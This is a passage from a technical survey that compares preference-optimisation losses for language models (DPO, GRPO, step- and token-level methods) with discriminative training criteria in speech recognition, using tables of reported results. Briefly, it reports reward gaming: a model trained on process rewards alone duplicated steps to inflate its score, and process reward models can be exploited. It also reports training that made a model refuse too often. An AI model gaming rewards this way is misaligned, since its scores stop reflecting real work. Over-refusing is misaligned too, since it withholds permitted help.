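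Chosen responses still lost probability under SquaredPO, though less than under DPO. Of the chosen responses that lost probability in the first training pass, only 4.21% kept losing it in every later pass under SquaredPO, compared with nearly all under DPO. The condition on the minimum is necessary for preventing displacement, but the paper does not prove that it is sufficient.

### Results across values of beta

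Najafi and Fyshe trained models with DPO for five passes at $\beta = 0.01$, 0.05 and 0.5, and compared their answers with those of the starting model, so a win rate of 50% means no change. At $\beta = 0.01$, a model with 360 million parameters won 71.8% of comparisons after one pass and 53.2% after five. At the same setting, Llama-3.2-1B fell from 44.7% to 11.8%, but with $\beta = 0.05$ it reached 51.4% late in training. For Llama-3-8B, $\beta = 0.01$ gave the best result, 64.5%.

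A small $\beta$ can therefore give the best model or ruin it, depending on the model and the length of training. The usual check, how often the loss ranks held-out pairs correctly, does not detect this failure. Najafi and Fyshe first selected settings this way, and $\beta = 0.01$ scored best for every model, including the one that collapsed. Sak and colleagues had the same problem with the held-out MMI criterion.

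When training runs for several rounds, the designer also has to decide whether to keep the original reference model or replace it with the latest model. The maths-agent experiments compared both options over three rounds.

| Reference model | $\beta$ | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updated every round | 0.01 | 81.7 | 50.1 |
| Updated every round | 0.1 | 83.9 | 51.2 |
| Updated every round | 0.5 | 82.8 | 49.7 |
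| Fixed | 0.1 | 79.9 | 48.0 |

Updating the reference model mattered more than the choice of $\beta$. The smallest $\beta$ gave the largest improvement in the first round, but the models trained with it soon produced less varied solutions and improved less in later rounds. An updated reference model acts like the constant $D$ in the Gaussian update formula, which limits the size of each step but not the total distance moved. The freedom to move further overall seems to help on problems with checkable answers.

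It carries more risk if the rounds have different goals, because the later loss does not include the earlier preferences. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two objectives in turn and reset the reference model between them. Training for harmlessness after helpfulness cut the average lead of the more helpful responses, relative to the original model, from 0.73 to 0.23. But on another dataset with a much stronger safety signal, the lead of the harmless responses grew from 14.1 to 16.9 during later training for helpfulness.

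### What published recipes adopted

The Llama 3 report (2024) describes an early use of a likelihood term in training a large model. *AIPO* (2024) adds the same term, divided by length, to its own loss, citing the Llama 3 report and Pang and colleagues as precedents. It justifies the term on the grounds that rapid changes in the output distribution may be unstable, but also reports that performance improved without the term even as the log-probabilities of both responses fell.

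Researchers agree more about learning rates. Lambert recalls in *Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO became popular only after people discovered that it needed surprisingly low ones. The table compares three research recipes.

| Recipe | Learning rate | $\beta$ | Likelihood term | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues | $7 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.1 | Yes, per token | 3 or 4 |
| Maths agents | $2 \times 10^{-7}$ to $4 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.1 | No | 3 |
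| Yuan and colleagues | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ or $10^{-6}$ | 0.01 or 0.1 | No | 1 |

Yuan and colleagues used a rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$ for supervised fine-tuning, which is 20 to 40 times higher. In the maths-agent experiments, a rate of $10^{-6}$ destroyed the model's reasoning within a few steps. A direct comparison with and without the likelihood term supports its use in the first two recipes. Pang and colleagues' results also partly support the number of rounds. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 73.1% to 78.0%, 81.1% and 81.6% over their four rounds, while one round with twice as many pairs reached only 74.8%.

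Length normalisation is less settled. Pang and colleagues normalise the likelihood term but not the DPO scores, while SimPO normalises its scores. Yuan and colleagues avoid normalisation because they consider it too sensitive to other settings. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) instead controls length when selecting the data. It samples four responses from the fine-tuned model, pairs the ones a judge model scores highest and lowest, and drops any pair in which one response is more than 1.5 times as long as the other.

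Sampling the chosen response from the model itself is also a kind of anchor, because the response is already likely under the model. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), whose recipe uses more than 100,000 preference pairs, compares two sources of chosen refusals for unsafe requests. Refusals written by people were improbable under the fine-tuned model, and training on them made the model refuse too often and lose other abilities. Training on refusals that the model had generated itself, with the help of a special instruction, taught it to refuse unsafe requests without these side effects. Adding a likelihood term would not have solved the problem with the human-written refusals, because it would have pushed the model even harder towards that improbable text.

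### Nothing that matches I-smoothing's use of counts

I-smoothing holds back a Gaussian with 20 frames of data much more than one with 2,000. None of the preference methods described here adjusts for the number of examples in this way. $\beta$ and $\alpha$ are the same for all parameters. HyPO adapts to how the reference model ranks a pair, and DPO-Positive and SquaredPO adapt to how far a response has moved, but a rare kind of request with five preference pairs still gets the same anchor per pair as a common one with 5,000.

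The closest finding to I-smoothing is that the likelihood term helped an undertrained model and hurt a well-trained one. That effect depended on how much earlier training the whole model had received, whereas I-smoothing works separately for each Gaussian. Smoothing each parameter separately is difficult in a neural network because every example affects most of the parameters, and no parameter has its own data count. F-smoothing uses a fixed mixture for the same reason.

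## Language-model experiments: credit for tokens, steps and whole responses

The likelihood terms and penalties described above act on whole responses, and so does the DPO loss, whose score for a response is a sum over its tokens:

$$\beta\,\Delta(y) = \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \beta\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

Every token in the chosen response therefore gets the same gradient on its log-probability, $+\beta\,\sigma(-h)$, and every token in the rejected response gets $-\beta\,\sigma(-h)$.

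### Two answers that differ in one step

Suppose that in a math problem Ana buys three boxes of 12 pencils and gives away 6. The chosen answer is "3 × 12 = 36. 36 − 6 = 30. Ana has 30 left." The rejected answer is "Three boxes hold 36 pencils. Taking away 6 leaves 28. So Ana has 28." Only the subtraction is wrong. With $\beta = 0.1$, the first DPO update has a gradient of −0.05 on every token of the rejected answer, including the correct 36 and the last 28, which correctly repeats the result of the previous step.

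If both answers had opened with "3 × 12 = 36. 36 − 6 =", the increase and decrease in those tokens' probabilities would have cancelled exactly. When the wording differs, training raises the probability of "36" in one context and lowers it in another, and the net effect depends on how the model's parameters link the two contexts. Over a large dataset, some of the harm should average out, because correct arithmetic appears in both chosen and rejected responses, while errors appear mostly in rejected ones.

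### Reading DPO as token-level rewards

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, show that DPO also has a token-level interpretation. They treat each token as an action with its own reward $r_t$. For the model $\pi^*$ that best trades total reward against the KL penalty,

$$\beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} = r_t + V_{t+1} - V_t,$$

where $V_t$ is the value of the text before token $t$, meaning the future reward to expect from there, less the penalty. A token's log-ratio thus measures how much the token improves the prospects of the response. Summed over a response, the values cancel except for the one at the prompt, which is the same for both responses. What remains is the ordinary DPO loss.

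A DPO-trained model can therefore represent any token-level reward, up to changes that affect neither the preferences nor the best model, but it may not learn the right one. Each preference pair provides one label for the difference between two sums of token rewards, and each sum can be divided among its tokens in many ways. Rafailov and colleagues accordingly say that how close the learned credit comes to the true credit depends on the training data.

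Their evidence is a handful of examples, and they call for a larger study. They trained Pythia 2.8B on summaries of Reddit posts, then took a correct summary about a job offer and changed the salary from 38k to 250k and the "entry level" position to a "management" one. The altered words stood out in the token scores, which hardly changed elsewhere.

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards models for judging whole solutions correctly and tests whether they also get better at judging single steps. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 improved at both. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved quickly on whole solutions, but its step-level score got worse later in training. So labels on whole solutions can teach a model to judge single steps, but whether they do depends on the starting model.

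### Where finer-grained methods get their signal

Methods that weight tokens separately need a source for the weights. The table draws on *GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026), the survey by Liu and colleagues, and *Se-DPO* (Zhao, Wang and Wu, 2026).

| Method | What sets the weight of a token |
|---|---|
| Token-level DPO (TDPO) | Nothing: weights are equal, but each token has its own KL term |
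| TIS-DPO | The gap in probability between two contrasting models, one favouring good answers and one bad |
| TI-DPO | How strongly the output depends on the token, measured by gradients |
| AAO | Whether the other response contains a similar token |
| SparsePO | A mask learned during training |
| Se-DPO | The strength and reliability of the token's own implicit reward, updated as training proceeds |
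| GAW-PO | Whether lowering the token would also lower chosen responses |

*TGDPO* (2025) uses the implicit rewards directly, so a token in a rejected response can count as preferred if its reward is positive. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) prompts a language model to judge the pair of responses and takes the token weights from the model's attention when judging.

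None of these signals is a label for the token. AAO, for example, compares tokens without their context, so it would spare a wrong number that appears elsewhere in the chosen answer. GAW-PO does use context. For each rejected token, it computes the gradient that would raise the token's probability and takes the dot product with the corresponding gradient for chosen responses. A large positive product means pushing the token down would also lower the probability of chosen responses, so the token gets a smaller weight. The formula keeps all weights between 0.27 and 0.73, so even the most protected token is still pushed down about a quarter as hard as in DPO.

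Step-level methods try to locate the error in a response. According to *Full-Step-DPO* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2025), Step-DPO keeps the correct steps before the first wrong one as part of the prompt, then contrasts a correct next step with the wrong one. A person or a strong model such as GPT-4 has to find the error.

Full-Step-DPO weights every step by a score from a process reward model, a network that rates single steps. To train this network, Xu and colleagues sample 32 solutions per problem and label every step correct if the solution's final answer is right, and incorrect otherwise. A correct step in a failed solution is therefore labeled incorrect, but if similar steps also appear in successful solutions, the network learns an intermediate score. In a rejected solution, step $i$ with score $r_i$ gets the weight $e^{-\gamma r_i}/\sum_j e^{-\gamma r_j}$, where $\gamma$ controls how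 sharply the weights differ.

Suppose the three rejected steps in the pencil problem score 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, and $\gamma = 1$. The gradients per token at the start are then as follows.

| Step of the rejected answer | DPO | Step-DPO | Full-Step-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three boxes hold 36 pencils. (correct) | −0.05 | 0 | −0.009 |
| Taking away 6 leaves 28. (wrong) | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.020 |
| So Ana has 28. (follows from the error) | −0.05 | 0 | −0.020 |

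Xu and colleagues describe their method as equivalent to DPO when $\gamma$ approaches zero. But the weights in a solution sum to one, so in that limit each step's weight is one divided by the number of steps. A step in a six-step solution therefore gets half the weight of a step in a three-step solution, whereas DPO gives both the same weight.

### Does finer credit improve the model?

Dutulescu and colleagues used several losses to train the same 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on the same 209,000 preference pairs. The average score on 11 benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning, code and question answering was 39.86 before training and 41.02 after DPO, which assigns credit to the whole response. Three methods that weight individual tokens did about as well, with TIS-DPO scoring 41.34, TI-DPO 40.91 and AAO 40.52.

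GAW-PO reached 41.99, but it used five times DPO's learning rate. When both methods used the higher rate, they behaved similarly at large values of $\beta$, so the one-point lead may have little to do with token weights. They differed at small $\beta$. DPO performed best at about $\beta = 0.02$ and lost almost all its performance at 0.002, where GAW-PO performed best. Dutulescu and colleagues also ran their cleanest test of granularity at $\beta = 0.002$, changing only the weights on the rejected tokens.

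| Weights on rejected tokens | Average of 11 benchmarks | HumanEval+ (code) | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| From gradients | 47.82 | 75.35 | 76.63 |
| 0.489 for every token | 45.73 | 62.40 | 76.71 |
| Random, between 0 and 1 | 44.46 | 53.88 | 76.61 |

Roughly halving the weight on rejected responses, without assigning credit any more finely, produced most of the recovery. With equal weights, the update is the chosen response's gradient minus 0.489 times the rejected one's, which amounts to a mixture of DPO and likelihood training on the chosen response. The H-criterion in speech recognition similarly subtracts only a fraction of the denominator statistics.

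Placing the weights well added another 2.1 points, more than half of which came from HumanEval+. It made no clear difference on mathematics, even though the usual argument for finer credit is that a rejected answer can contain correct arithmetic. Code may benefit more because a rejected program can share most of its structure with a correct one.

Experiments with step-level pairs also show small effects on mathematics. *MDPO* (2025) trained Qwen2-7B-Instruct and measured accuracy on MATH and on GSM-HARD, a version of GSM8K with larger numbers.

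| Training | GSM-HARD | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.1 | 54.2 |
| DPO | 42.6 | 54.6 |
| Step-DPO | 42.9 | 55.1 |

In Xu and colleagues' comparison, DPO on whole solutions beat Step-DPO on GSM8K for one starting model, by 87.3% to 86.6%. The test has 1,319 problems, so the 0.7-point gap is about nine problems and could be due to chance. The methods also trained on different pairs built from the same problems, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the unit of credit. Full-Step-DPO outperformed both methods overall, but it also used a new reward model to select its pairs.

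Larger gains appear on open-ended requests. Zhao and colleagues report improvements over DPO of up to 9.8 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 12.2 on Arena-Hard, each the best result from several settings.

### Process rewards in reinforcement learning

GRPO has the same limitation as DPO because it gives every token in a sampled response the same advantage. Zhang's (2026) survey of credit assignment, *From Reasoning to Agentic*, says that this works reasonably well for a single answer of a few thousand tokens, because only a few of its decisions are critical. It works much less well for agents, which may act for 100 turns before learning whether they succeeded.

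In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K using GRPO with five samples per problem, varying only the reward. The outcome reward is one for a correct final answer and zero otherwise. The process reward is the share of steps whose result matches a calculation in the dataset's worked solution, with a penalty for overly long solutions. The last two columns come from a subset of 45 questions.

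| Reward | Accuracy | Logically valid solutions | Steps beyond the worked solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.1% | 56% | 3.0 |
| Outcome only | 53.8% | 40% | 3.6 |
| 10% process, 90% outcome | 49.3% | – | – |
| Half and half | 57.4% | – | – |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.1% | 60% | 3.5 |
| Process only | 63.7% | 22% | 6.5 |

The process reward raised accuracy by 10 points over the outcome reward. However, GRPO still gave each response a single score, so individual tokens got no separate credit. The gain more likely came from the graded reward's ability to rank wrong answers. If the model solves a problem 10% of the time, all five samples are wrong in 59% of groups, and an outcome reward then provides no gradient. The dip with 10% process reward breaks the trend. Palandye and colleagues attribute the dip to conflicting signals, but it could also be variation between runs.

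The model trained on process rewards alone also produced the fewest valid solutions and the most extra steps, contrary to the paper's abstract. It sometimes duplicated steps, which can raise the share of matches without improving the reasoning. Adding a small share of outcome reward largely prevented this.

In multi-step data analysis, *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) also reports better results from process rewards than from outcome rewards alone. With outcome rewards, the model's outputs lost variety and the reward stopped rising after about 200 steps.

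Assigning credit to individual steps requires estimating how each one changed the chance of success. VinePPO, as Zhang describes it, samples several continuations from a point in the response and counts how many reach the right answer. If 90% succeed after "Three boxes hold 36 pencils" and 5% after "Taking away 6 leaves 28", the second step is at fault. This success rate is the nearest counterpart to the average accuracy that MPE computes for the paths through an arc. But sampling eight continuations at each of ten steps adds 80 partial answers for a single response. A process reward model avoids this extra sampling during training, but *VeriGate* (2026) notes that such a model can be biased and exploited, while checking the final answer gives reliable but sparse feedback.

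For agents, *VETTA* (2026) assigns credit to both turns and tokens. Each turn gets an advantage, and small corrections adjust it for each token, averaging zero over the turn. In one household task, the final turn had an advantage of 1.88, and the correction raised it to 2.30 for the word "desklamp", the object the agent needed to use.

### How length changes the score

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that summed log-probabilities can favour short responses, because each extra token lowers the total. This applies fully to losses without a reference model. In DPO, both responses' scores start at zero regardless of length, and the bias depends on how training changes the token probabilities.

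For example, take a chosen response of 300 tokens and a rejected one of 100, with $\beta = 0.1$. If training raises every token's log-probability by 0.02, the log-ratios are 6 and 2, and the gap $h$ is +0.4. If training lowers every token's log-probability by 0.02, the gap is −0.4. A uniform increase per token therefore favours the longer response and a uniform decrease penalises it, though neither changes which tokens the model prefers.

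Judges often prefer longer responses, so the model can reduce the loss by favouring length in general. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that DPO then encourages verbosity. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), DPO's score correlates only weakly with length on data like the training pairs, but substantially on the trained model's own outputs. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, a search that kept the five most probable partial summaries raised win rates by 10% to 15%. With wider searches, the summaries became extremely long and win rates fell.

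Length normalisation divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens in the response, which makes the gap zero in both cases above. *Limite 1B* (2026) trains a small model this way with $\beta = 5$. Each token in a 50-token response then gets the same factor as in ordinary DPO with $\beta = 0.1$, and each token in a 500-token response gets a tenth of that.

With length normalisation, the gradients on an opening shared by both responses no longer cancel if the responses differ in length. With $\beta = 5$, a chosen response of 100 tokens and a rejected one of 200, each shared token starts with a gradient of 0.025 − 0.0125 = +0.0125, so training raises the opening's probability. If the chosen response is the longer one, training lowers it.

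Reported results differ on whether length normalisation improves DPO. *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) describes length-normalised DPO as more stable and its responses as more concise, but normalisation significantly lowered the attention-weighted method's scores on Arena-Hard and MT-Bench, another test of open-ended answers. The *Hitchhiker's Guide* says that normalisation can hurt instruction-following and that the plain sum is more common in production. The question is hard to settle with benchmarks because even length-controlled scores can change with the length a model is told to write. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that telling one model to write longer or shorter answers moved its length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate between 23% and 29%.

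Reinforcement learning for agents has a similar problem. *How Much, Then Where* (2026) observes that when the loss averages over all tokens, two actions with equal credit contribute in proportion to their length, so a 200-token action counts ten times as much as a 20-token one.

### Joining two pairs into one

In speech, the weight that MCE gives a word depends on how the recording is cut into utterances. DPO's weights similarly depend on how the text is divided into preference pairs. Suppose two questions each have a preference pair with $h = 1$, so each pair has a weight of 0.27. If we join the questions into one prompt, the chosen answers into one response and the rejected answers into another, and the log-ratios add up, the gap $h$ becomes 2 and the weight falls to 0.12.

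MMI over all four combinations of answers would keep the weight at 0.27, because its denominator would include the responses with one good and one bad answer. DPO compares only the all-good and all-bad responses. This matters for long responses with many parts. If nine parts have a gap of +1 and one has a gap of −1, the total is 8 and the weight is 0.0003, so training almost stops even though the model still prefers the wrong version of one part. On its own, that part would have a weight of 0.73.

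### Why phone accuracy does not carry over to free text

MPE can add up local scores because a program can compare each phone with the correct transcript at the same point in the recording. Free text has no time axis for lining up a response with a reference solution. Ana's remaining pencils can also be counted as two full boxes of 12 plus 6, so "2 × 12 = 24. 24 + 6 = 30" is a correct solution. Palandye and colleagues' process reward would give the first step no credit, because 24 does not appear in the worked solution.

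Large language models also lack a lattice. An N-gram model conditions on only the last few words, so hypotheses that end in the same words can share everything that follows. A large language model conditions on the entire preceding text, so two answers that have diverged can no longer share a continuation, even if their later wording is identical.

Most research on finer credit for language models therefore deals with missing labels. Of the 42 methods that Zhang examined in full, 32 address the lack of a reliable check on intermediate steps. Even with such a check, someone has to decide where each step begins and ends. Liu and colleagues also warn that optimising single steps can make the whole answer less coherent.

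School mathematics with worked solutions is fairly close to the speech setting if most correct solutions follow the same route. Filling in a form or a structured record is closer still, because each field has a known value and the order of the fields doesn't matter. Agent tasks can also be close if a program can restore the environment to an earlier state and try two actions from the same point. Step-DPO creates a similar alignment in text by starting both steps from the same correct prefix, but the alignment lasts for only one step.

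## Direct comparisons: speech and translation models trained with both families of loss

A modern speech recogniser predicts a transcript one token at a time from the audio and the preceding tokens, so it is a language model whose prompt is a recording. A translation model works the same way, but its prompt is a sentence in another language. Researchers can train either kind of model with MWER, DPO or GRPO and score the output against a known transcript or a human translation. These systems are the best available test of whether the lessons from speech recognition transfer, because researchers can compare the two families of loss on the same type of model without relying on a judge's taste.

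None of the studies below tests MWER or MMI against DPO or full GRPO on the same model, so most conclusions come from comparisons between separate experiments.

### Expected word errors from samples and lists

Graves and Jaitly minimised the expected word errors of an end-to-end recogniser in 2014 by averaging over transcripts sampled from the model. Shannon used a similar method for conventional recognisers in 2017. Later that year, Prabhavalkar, Sainath and colleagues (2017), in *Minimum Word Error Rate Training for Attention-based Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, replaced the samples with an N-best list from the recogniser's own search. For one utterance, their loss is

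$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MWER}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat P(y_i)\,\big(W(y_i) - \bar W\big) \;-\; \lambda \log P(y^* \mid x),$$

where $W(y_i)$ is the number of word errors in hypothesis $y_i$, $\bar W$ is the average over the list, and $\hat P$ is the model's probability rescaled to sum to one over the list. The last term is cross-entropy on the correct transcript, with $\lambda = 0.01$. Subtracting $\bar W$, the same baseline as in REINFORCE, has no effect on the gradient here, because the rescaled probabilities always sum to one.

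The experiments used 12,500 hours of Google voice searches and started from models already trained with cross-entropy. Sampling halved the expected number of word errors on held-out speech, but the WER of the recogniser's actual output got worse, probably because the recogniser's search considers only the most likely continuations, while sampling also draws unlikely ones. N-best lists avoided this problem, and four hypotheses worked about as well as longer lists. The table shows WER on the test set, with and without rescoring by a separate language model.

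| Recogniser | Cross-entropy | After MWER |
|---|---|---|
| One-directional | 8.1% | 7.5% |
| One-directional, rescored | 7.3% | 6.7% |
| Bidirectional | 7.2% | 6.9% |
| Bidirectional, rescored | 6.6% | 6.2% |

A conventional phone-based recogniser trained with sMBR scored 7.5% and 6.7% on the same test, so the one-directional model matched it only after its own discriminative training. There was no MMI run.

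These are relative gains of 4% to 8%. *Recent Advances in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition* (2021) notes that MWER helps end-to-end models less than it helps systems that combine a network with an HMM. It suggests that this is because end-to-end models have already trained on whole sequences, while the older networks trained on separate frames. Google's 2015 experiments with CTC networks are evidence against this explanation. Those networks also trained with a sequence loss first, yet sMBR still cut errors by 8% to 10%. They used a separate language model, which may matter more.

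### Sequence losses in translation

*Classical Structured Prediction Losses for Sequence to Sequence Learning* (Edunov, Ott and colleagues, 2017) compared seven losses on one German-to-English translation model trained on 160,000 sentence pairs. The comparison used BLEU, which measures the overlap of short word sequences with a human translation. Each sequence loss used 16 candidate translations from the current model and included some token-level likelihood training.

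| Loss | Closest speech criterion | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Token likelihood | MLE | 31.78 |
| Token likelihood with label smoothing | MLE | 32.23 |
| Sequence likelihood over the list | MMI | 32.68 |
| The same with a margin that grows with the errors | Boosted MMI | 32.71 |
| Margin over the strongest competitor | SVM | 32.55 |
| Margin over every candidate | SVM | 32.59 |
| Expected error over the list | MWER | 32.84 |

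Results varied by about 0.1 between random starts. Every sequence loss beat both token losses, and the choice among the sequence losses mattered less, as in the speech experiments of Veselý and colleagues. Training against only the strongest competitor did almost no harm, whereas Macherey's MCE system lost more than half its gain that way. Generating fresh candidates during training may explain the difference, because the strongest competitor then changes as the model learns.

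Other tests used five candidates and changed one part of the procedure at a time. Label smoothing alone scored 32.21, the expected-error loss alone 32.45, and the two together 32.85. When the candidates were generated once before training, the combination scored 32.44 and lost about two-thirds of its gain over label smoothing alone. But generating fresh candidates during training made it 26 times slower.

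The MMI-like losses in this comparison treat the model's own candidate with the best BLEU score as the correct answer, rather than the human translation. When Edunov and colleagues added the human translation to the candidate list, training could become unstable. The model learned to give low probability to nearly everything while keeping the human translation slightly more likely than the rest. Razin and colleagues named this effect likelihood displacement seven years later.

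### GRPO with word errors as the reward

By 2025, the same idea had returned as reinforcement learning in recognisers built on large language models, such as Alibaba's 7.7-billion-parameter Fun-ASR. An, Chen and colleagues (2025) observe in *Fun-ASR Technical Report* that GRPO becomes similar to MWER when the reward is based on WER, as the formulas above suggest.

They also added rewards for getting keywords right and penalties for invented text. An output in the wrong language, usually a translation instead of a transcript, got a reward of −1 regardless of its other qualities. Training took less than a day on 100,000 utterances, many chosen because the model had done badly on them. Averaged over six test sets, WER fell from 8.0% to 7.7% on complete recordings and from 9.2% to 8.3% when the model had to transcribe speech as it arrived. The baseline was the same model before reinforcement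 learning. They did not compare against MWER training or test each reward separately.

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Explore the Reinforcement Learning for the LLM based ASR and TTS system*, trained the same recogniser with different rewards and training data. They say they compare with MWER but report no MWER result. The table shows WER on recordings shorter than 10 seconds and on those longer than 20 seconds.

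| Reward | Training speech | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | – | 10.25% | 6.35% |
| WER | Random | 10.17% | 6.63% |
| WER, penalty for invented text | Random | 10.14% | 6.54% |
| WER, penalty for invented text | Random and long | 10.08% | 6.35% |
| WER, penalty for invented text | Hard and long | 10.01% | 6.25% |
| All, including keywords | All, including keyword-rich | 9.71% | 6.03% |

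The run with only the WER reward and random speech is the closest to plain MWER. It barely helped on short recordings and made results worse on long ones. A strong recogniser probably transcribes most random utterances equally well in every sample, which leaves little to learn from. Choosing hard utterances helped more than adding the penalty. The run in the last row improved the most, but it changed both the rewards and the data.

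Gao and colleagues credit the keyword reward and data with reducing invented words. Insertions on long recordings fell from 2.69% to 0.86% in the last step, but the reported totals imply that substitutions rose from 2.7% to 4.4%. Either substitutions replaced insertions or the table contains a misprint.

### Where GRPO made a large difference

In *Group Relative Policy Optimization for Speech Recognition*, Shivakumar, Gu and colleagues at Amazon (2025) report the largest gains. They fine-tuned language models with 2 and 8 billion parameters on about 88,000 hours of speech in five main languages, then ran up to 5,000 steps of GRPO on the same data with negative WER as the reward. Neither stage included the meeting recordings.

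| Test speech | 2B, before → after GRPO | 8B, before → after GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks, five languages | 5.48% → 5.49% | 4.87% → 4.95% |
| European Parliament, five languages | 10.12% → 9.47% | 9.66% → 8.98% |
| People's Speech, varied English | 23.5% → 21.5% | 25.5% → 21.4% |
| Meetings, headset microphones | 56.0% → 20.0% | 100.3% → 22.2% |
| Meetings, distant microphone | 87.9% → 37.6% | 228.0% → 39.7% |

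GRPO did not improve results on clean read speech but greatly improved them on meetings. For the smaller model on headset recordings, insertions fell from 38.4% to 2.8%, which accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Deletions rose slightly.

The likely cause is the first stage of training. Likelihood training always gives the model the correct preceding words, so it never learns what to do after it has begun to repeat itself. Sampling produces such runaway transcripts, and the WER reward penalises every extra word. An HMM recogniser cannot run on in this way because each phone it outputs must use up some frames of audio, so the older speech experiments offer no close precedent for this benefit. MWER on sampled transcripts might provide it too, but Shivakumar and colleagues ran no MWER or MMI baseline.

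A reward of one for a perfect transcript and zero for anything else gave an error rate of 22.3% on People's Speech, against 21.5% with the WER reward. The difference is probably because perfect transcripts are rare when errors are frequent. On the headset recordings, the two rewards performed equally well. Removing the penalty for diverging from the reference model made little difference.

One experiment compares GRPO with ordinary fine-tuning on the same meeting speech, a fair baseline that many preference studies lack. Starting from the smaller model, fine-tuning gave error rates of 19.2% on headset recordings and 44.3% on distant ones, compared with 15.6% and 32.0% for GRPO. GRPO's gain therefore did not come only from access to the correct transcripts. The paper also claims that GRPO without any meeting data beats fine-tuning on meeting data, but its figures support this only for the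 distant microphone.

*Diarization-Guided Qwen-ASR Adaptation for Multilingual Two-Speaker Conversational Speech* (Wu, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports very little gain from GRPO. The error rate, which also counts words assigned to the wrong speaker, fell from 30.53% to 24.30% with supervised fine-tuning, to 23.78% with synthetic speech, and to 23.70% with GRPO. GRPO used only two sampled transcripts per utterance, so dividing by the standard deviation produces the same pair of advantages, one positive and one negative, whether the transcripts differ by one error or by fifty. GRPO with two samples is therefore close to training on preference pairs, and it discards the error counts that distinguish MWER from preference training. This paper does not include an MWER run either.

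### An MWER run that collapsed

Novosad's 2026 experiments, in which MWER made a CTC recogniser much worse, seem to contradict the 2017 results. Novosad first analysed gradient noise. The forward-backward algorithm averages the gradient over all alignments of a transcript with the audio. On 250 utterances, the variance of this gradient was 3.9 times lower than with one sampled alignment and 3.0 times lower than with the single best one. A theorem guarantees the reduction relative to a sampled alignment, but the reduction relative to the best one is an empirical result. Lattice training has long averaged over alignments in the same way.

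Lower noise did not help. WER rose from 6.67% to at least 12.9% in every run, with or without GRPO's clipping. Novosad blames this on the near-identical candidates described earlier.

The form of the loss may be another cause. As written, it multiplies each candidate's log-probability by its WER relative to the list average, without the factor $\hat P$. Omitting it is correct for ordinary samples, because likely transcripts appear in them more often. But Novosad removed duplicates, so every distinct candidate counted equally.

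Suppose the correct transcript has probability 0.97 and three others, with one error each, have probability 0.01 each. The 2017 loss pushes the correct transcript up with strength 0.029 and each wrong one down with strength 0.0097. With equal weights, the strengths are 0.75 and 0.25, about 26 times as large, and they do not shrink as the wrong transcripts become less likely. The equal-weight loss also lacks the cross-entropy term that Prabhavalkar and colleagues found important for stable training.

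A second CTC model had more to gain, since choosing the best candidate would have cut its training WER by 0.74 points. MWER still raised its test WER from 7.07% to 7.31%. Novosad then replaced MWER with supervised training on an equal mix of the best candidate and the correct transcript. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, WER on a subset of the test speech rose from 4.9% to 65.5% within 800 steps, and at lower rates nothing changed. Half of that loss is ordinary training on correct transcripts, so the rise in WER suggests that the fine-tuning setup was fragile regardless of the loss. These results are a reason for caution when fine-tuning strong recognisers that have little left to learn from their training data, but they are weak evidence against MWER itself.

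### Three losses on one recogniser

*Customizing Speech Recognition Model with Large Language Model Feedback* (Ling and Ye, 2025) comes closest to a controlled comparison of losses. Ling and Ye adapted a 500-million-parameter Microsoft recogniser to new kinds of speech without correct transcripts. The recogniser generated 24 hypotheses per utterance, and they sampled eight for training. The reward for each was its log-probability under a text language model prompted with a description of the task, plus a weighted log-probability from the recogniser.

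They then trained in three ways. Rejection sampling fine-tunes on the hypothesis with the highest reward, DPO pairs that hypothesis with the lowest-reward one, and GRPO uses all eight hypotheses. The self-training baseline fine-tunes on the hypothesis that the recogniser itself scores highest. The table shows averages over food orders, voice commands and speech containing numbers. Entity WER covers names and other key terms.

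| Training | WER | Entity WER |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.98% | 28.98% |
| Self-training | 13.59% | 22.15% |
| Rejection sampling | 12.59% | 17.42% |
| DPO | 12.49% | 17.81% |
| GRPO | 12.49% | 18.17% |

Self-training and rejection sampling differ only in which hypothesis they select, and that difference changed WER by one point, while adding rejected hypotheses changed it by 0.1 point. In a larger test with 100 hours of training speech, rejection sampling and GRPO both lowered WER from 2.73% to 2.53%, and DPO lowered it to 2.59%. This agrees with Pan and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning on the best responses gave most of DPO's gain on open-ended requests.

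Ling and Ye suggest that the losses perform alike because transcription needs little complex reasoning. The adaptation sets, about 300 utterances for two of the three tasks, may also have been too small to reveal differences. The experiment includes neither MWER nor MMI, and because its reward measures plausibility rather than word errors, it does not show how the three losses would compare if correct transcripts were available.

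### Translations as rejected transcripts

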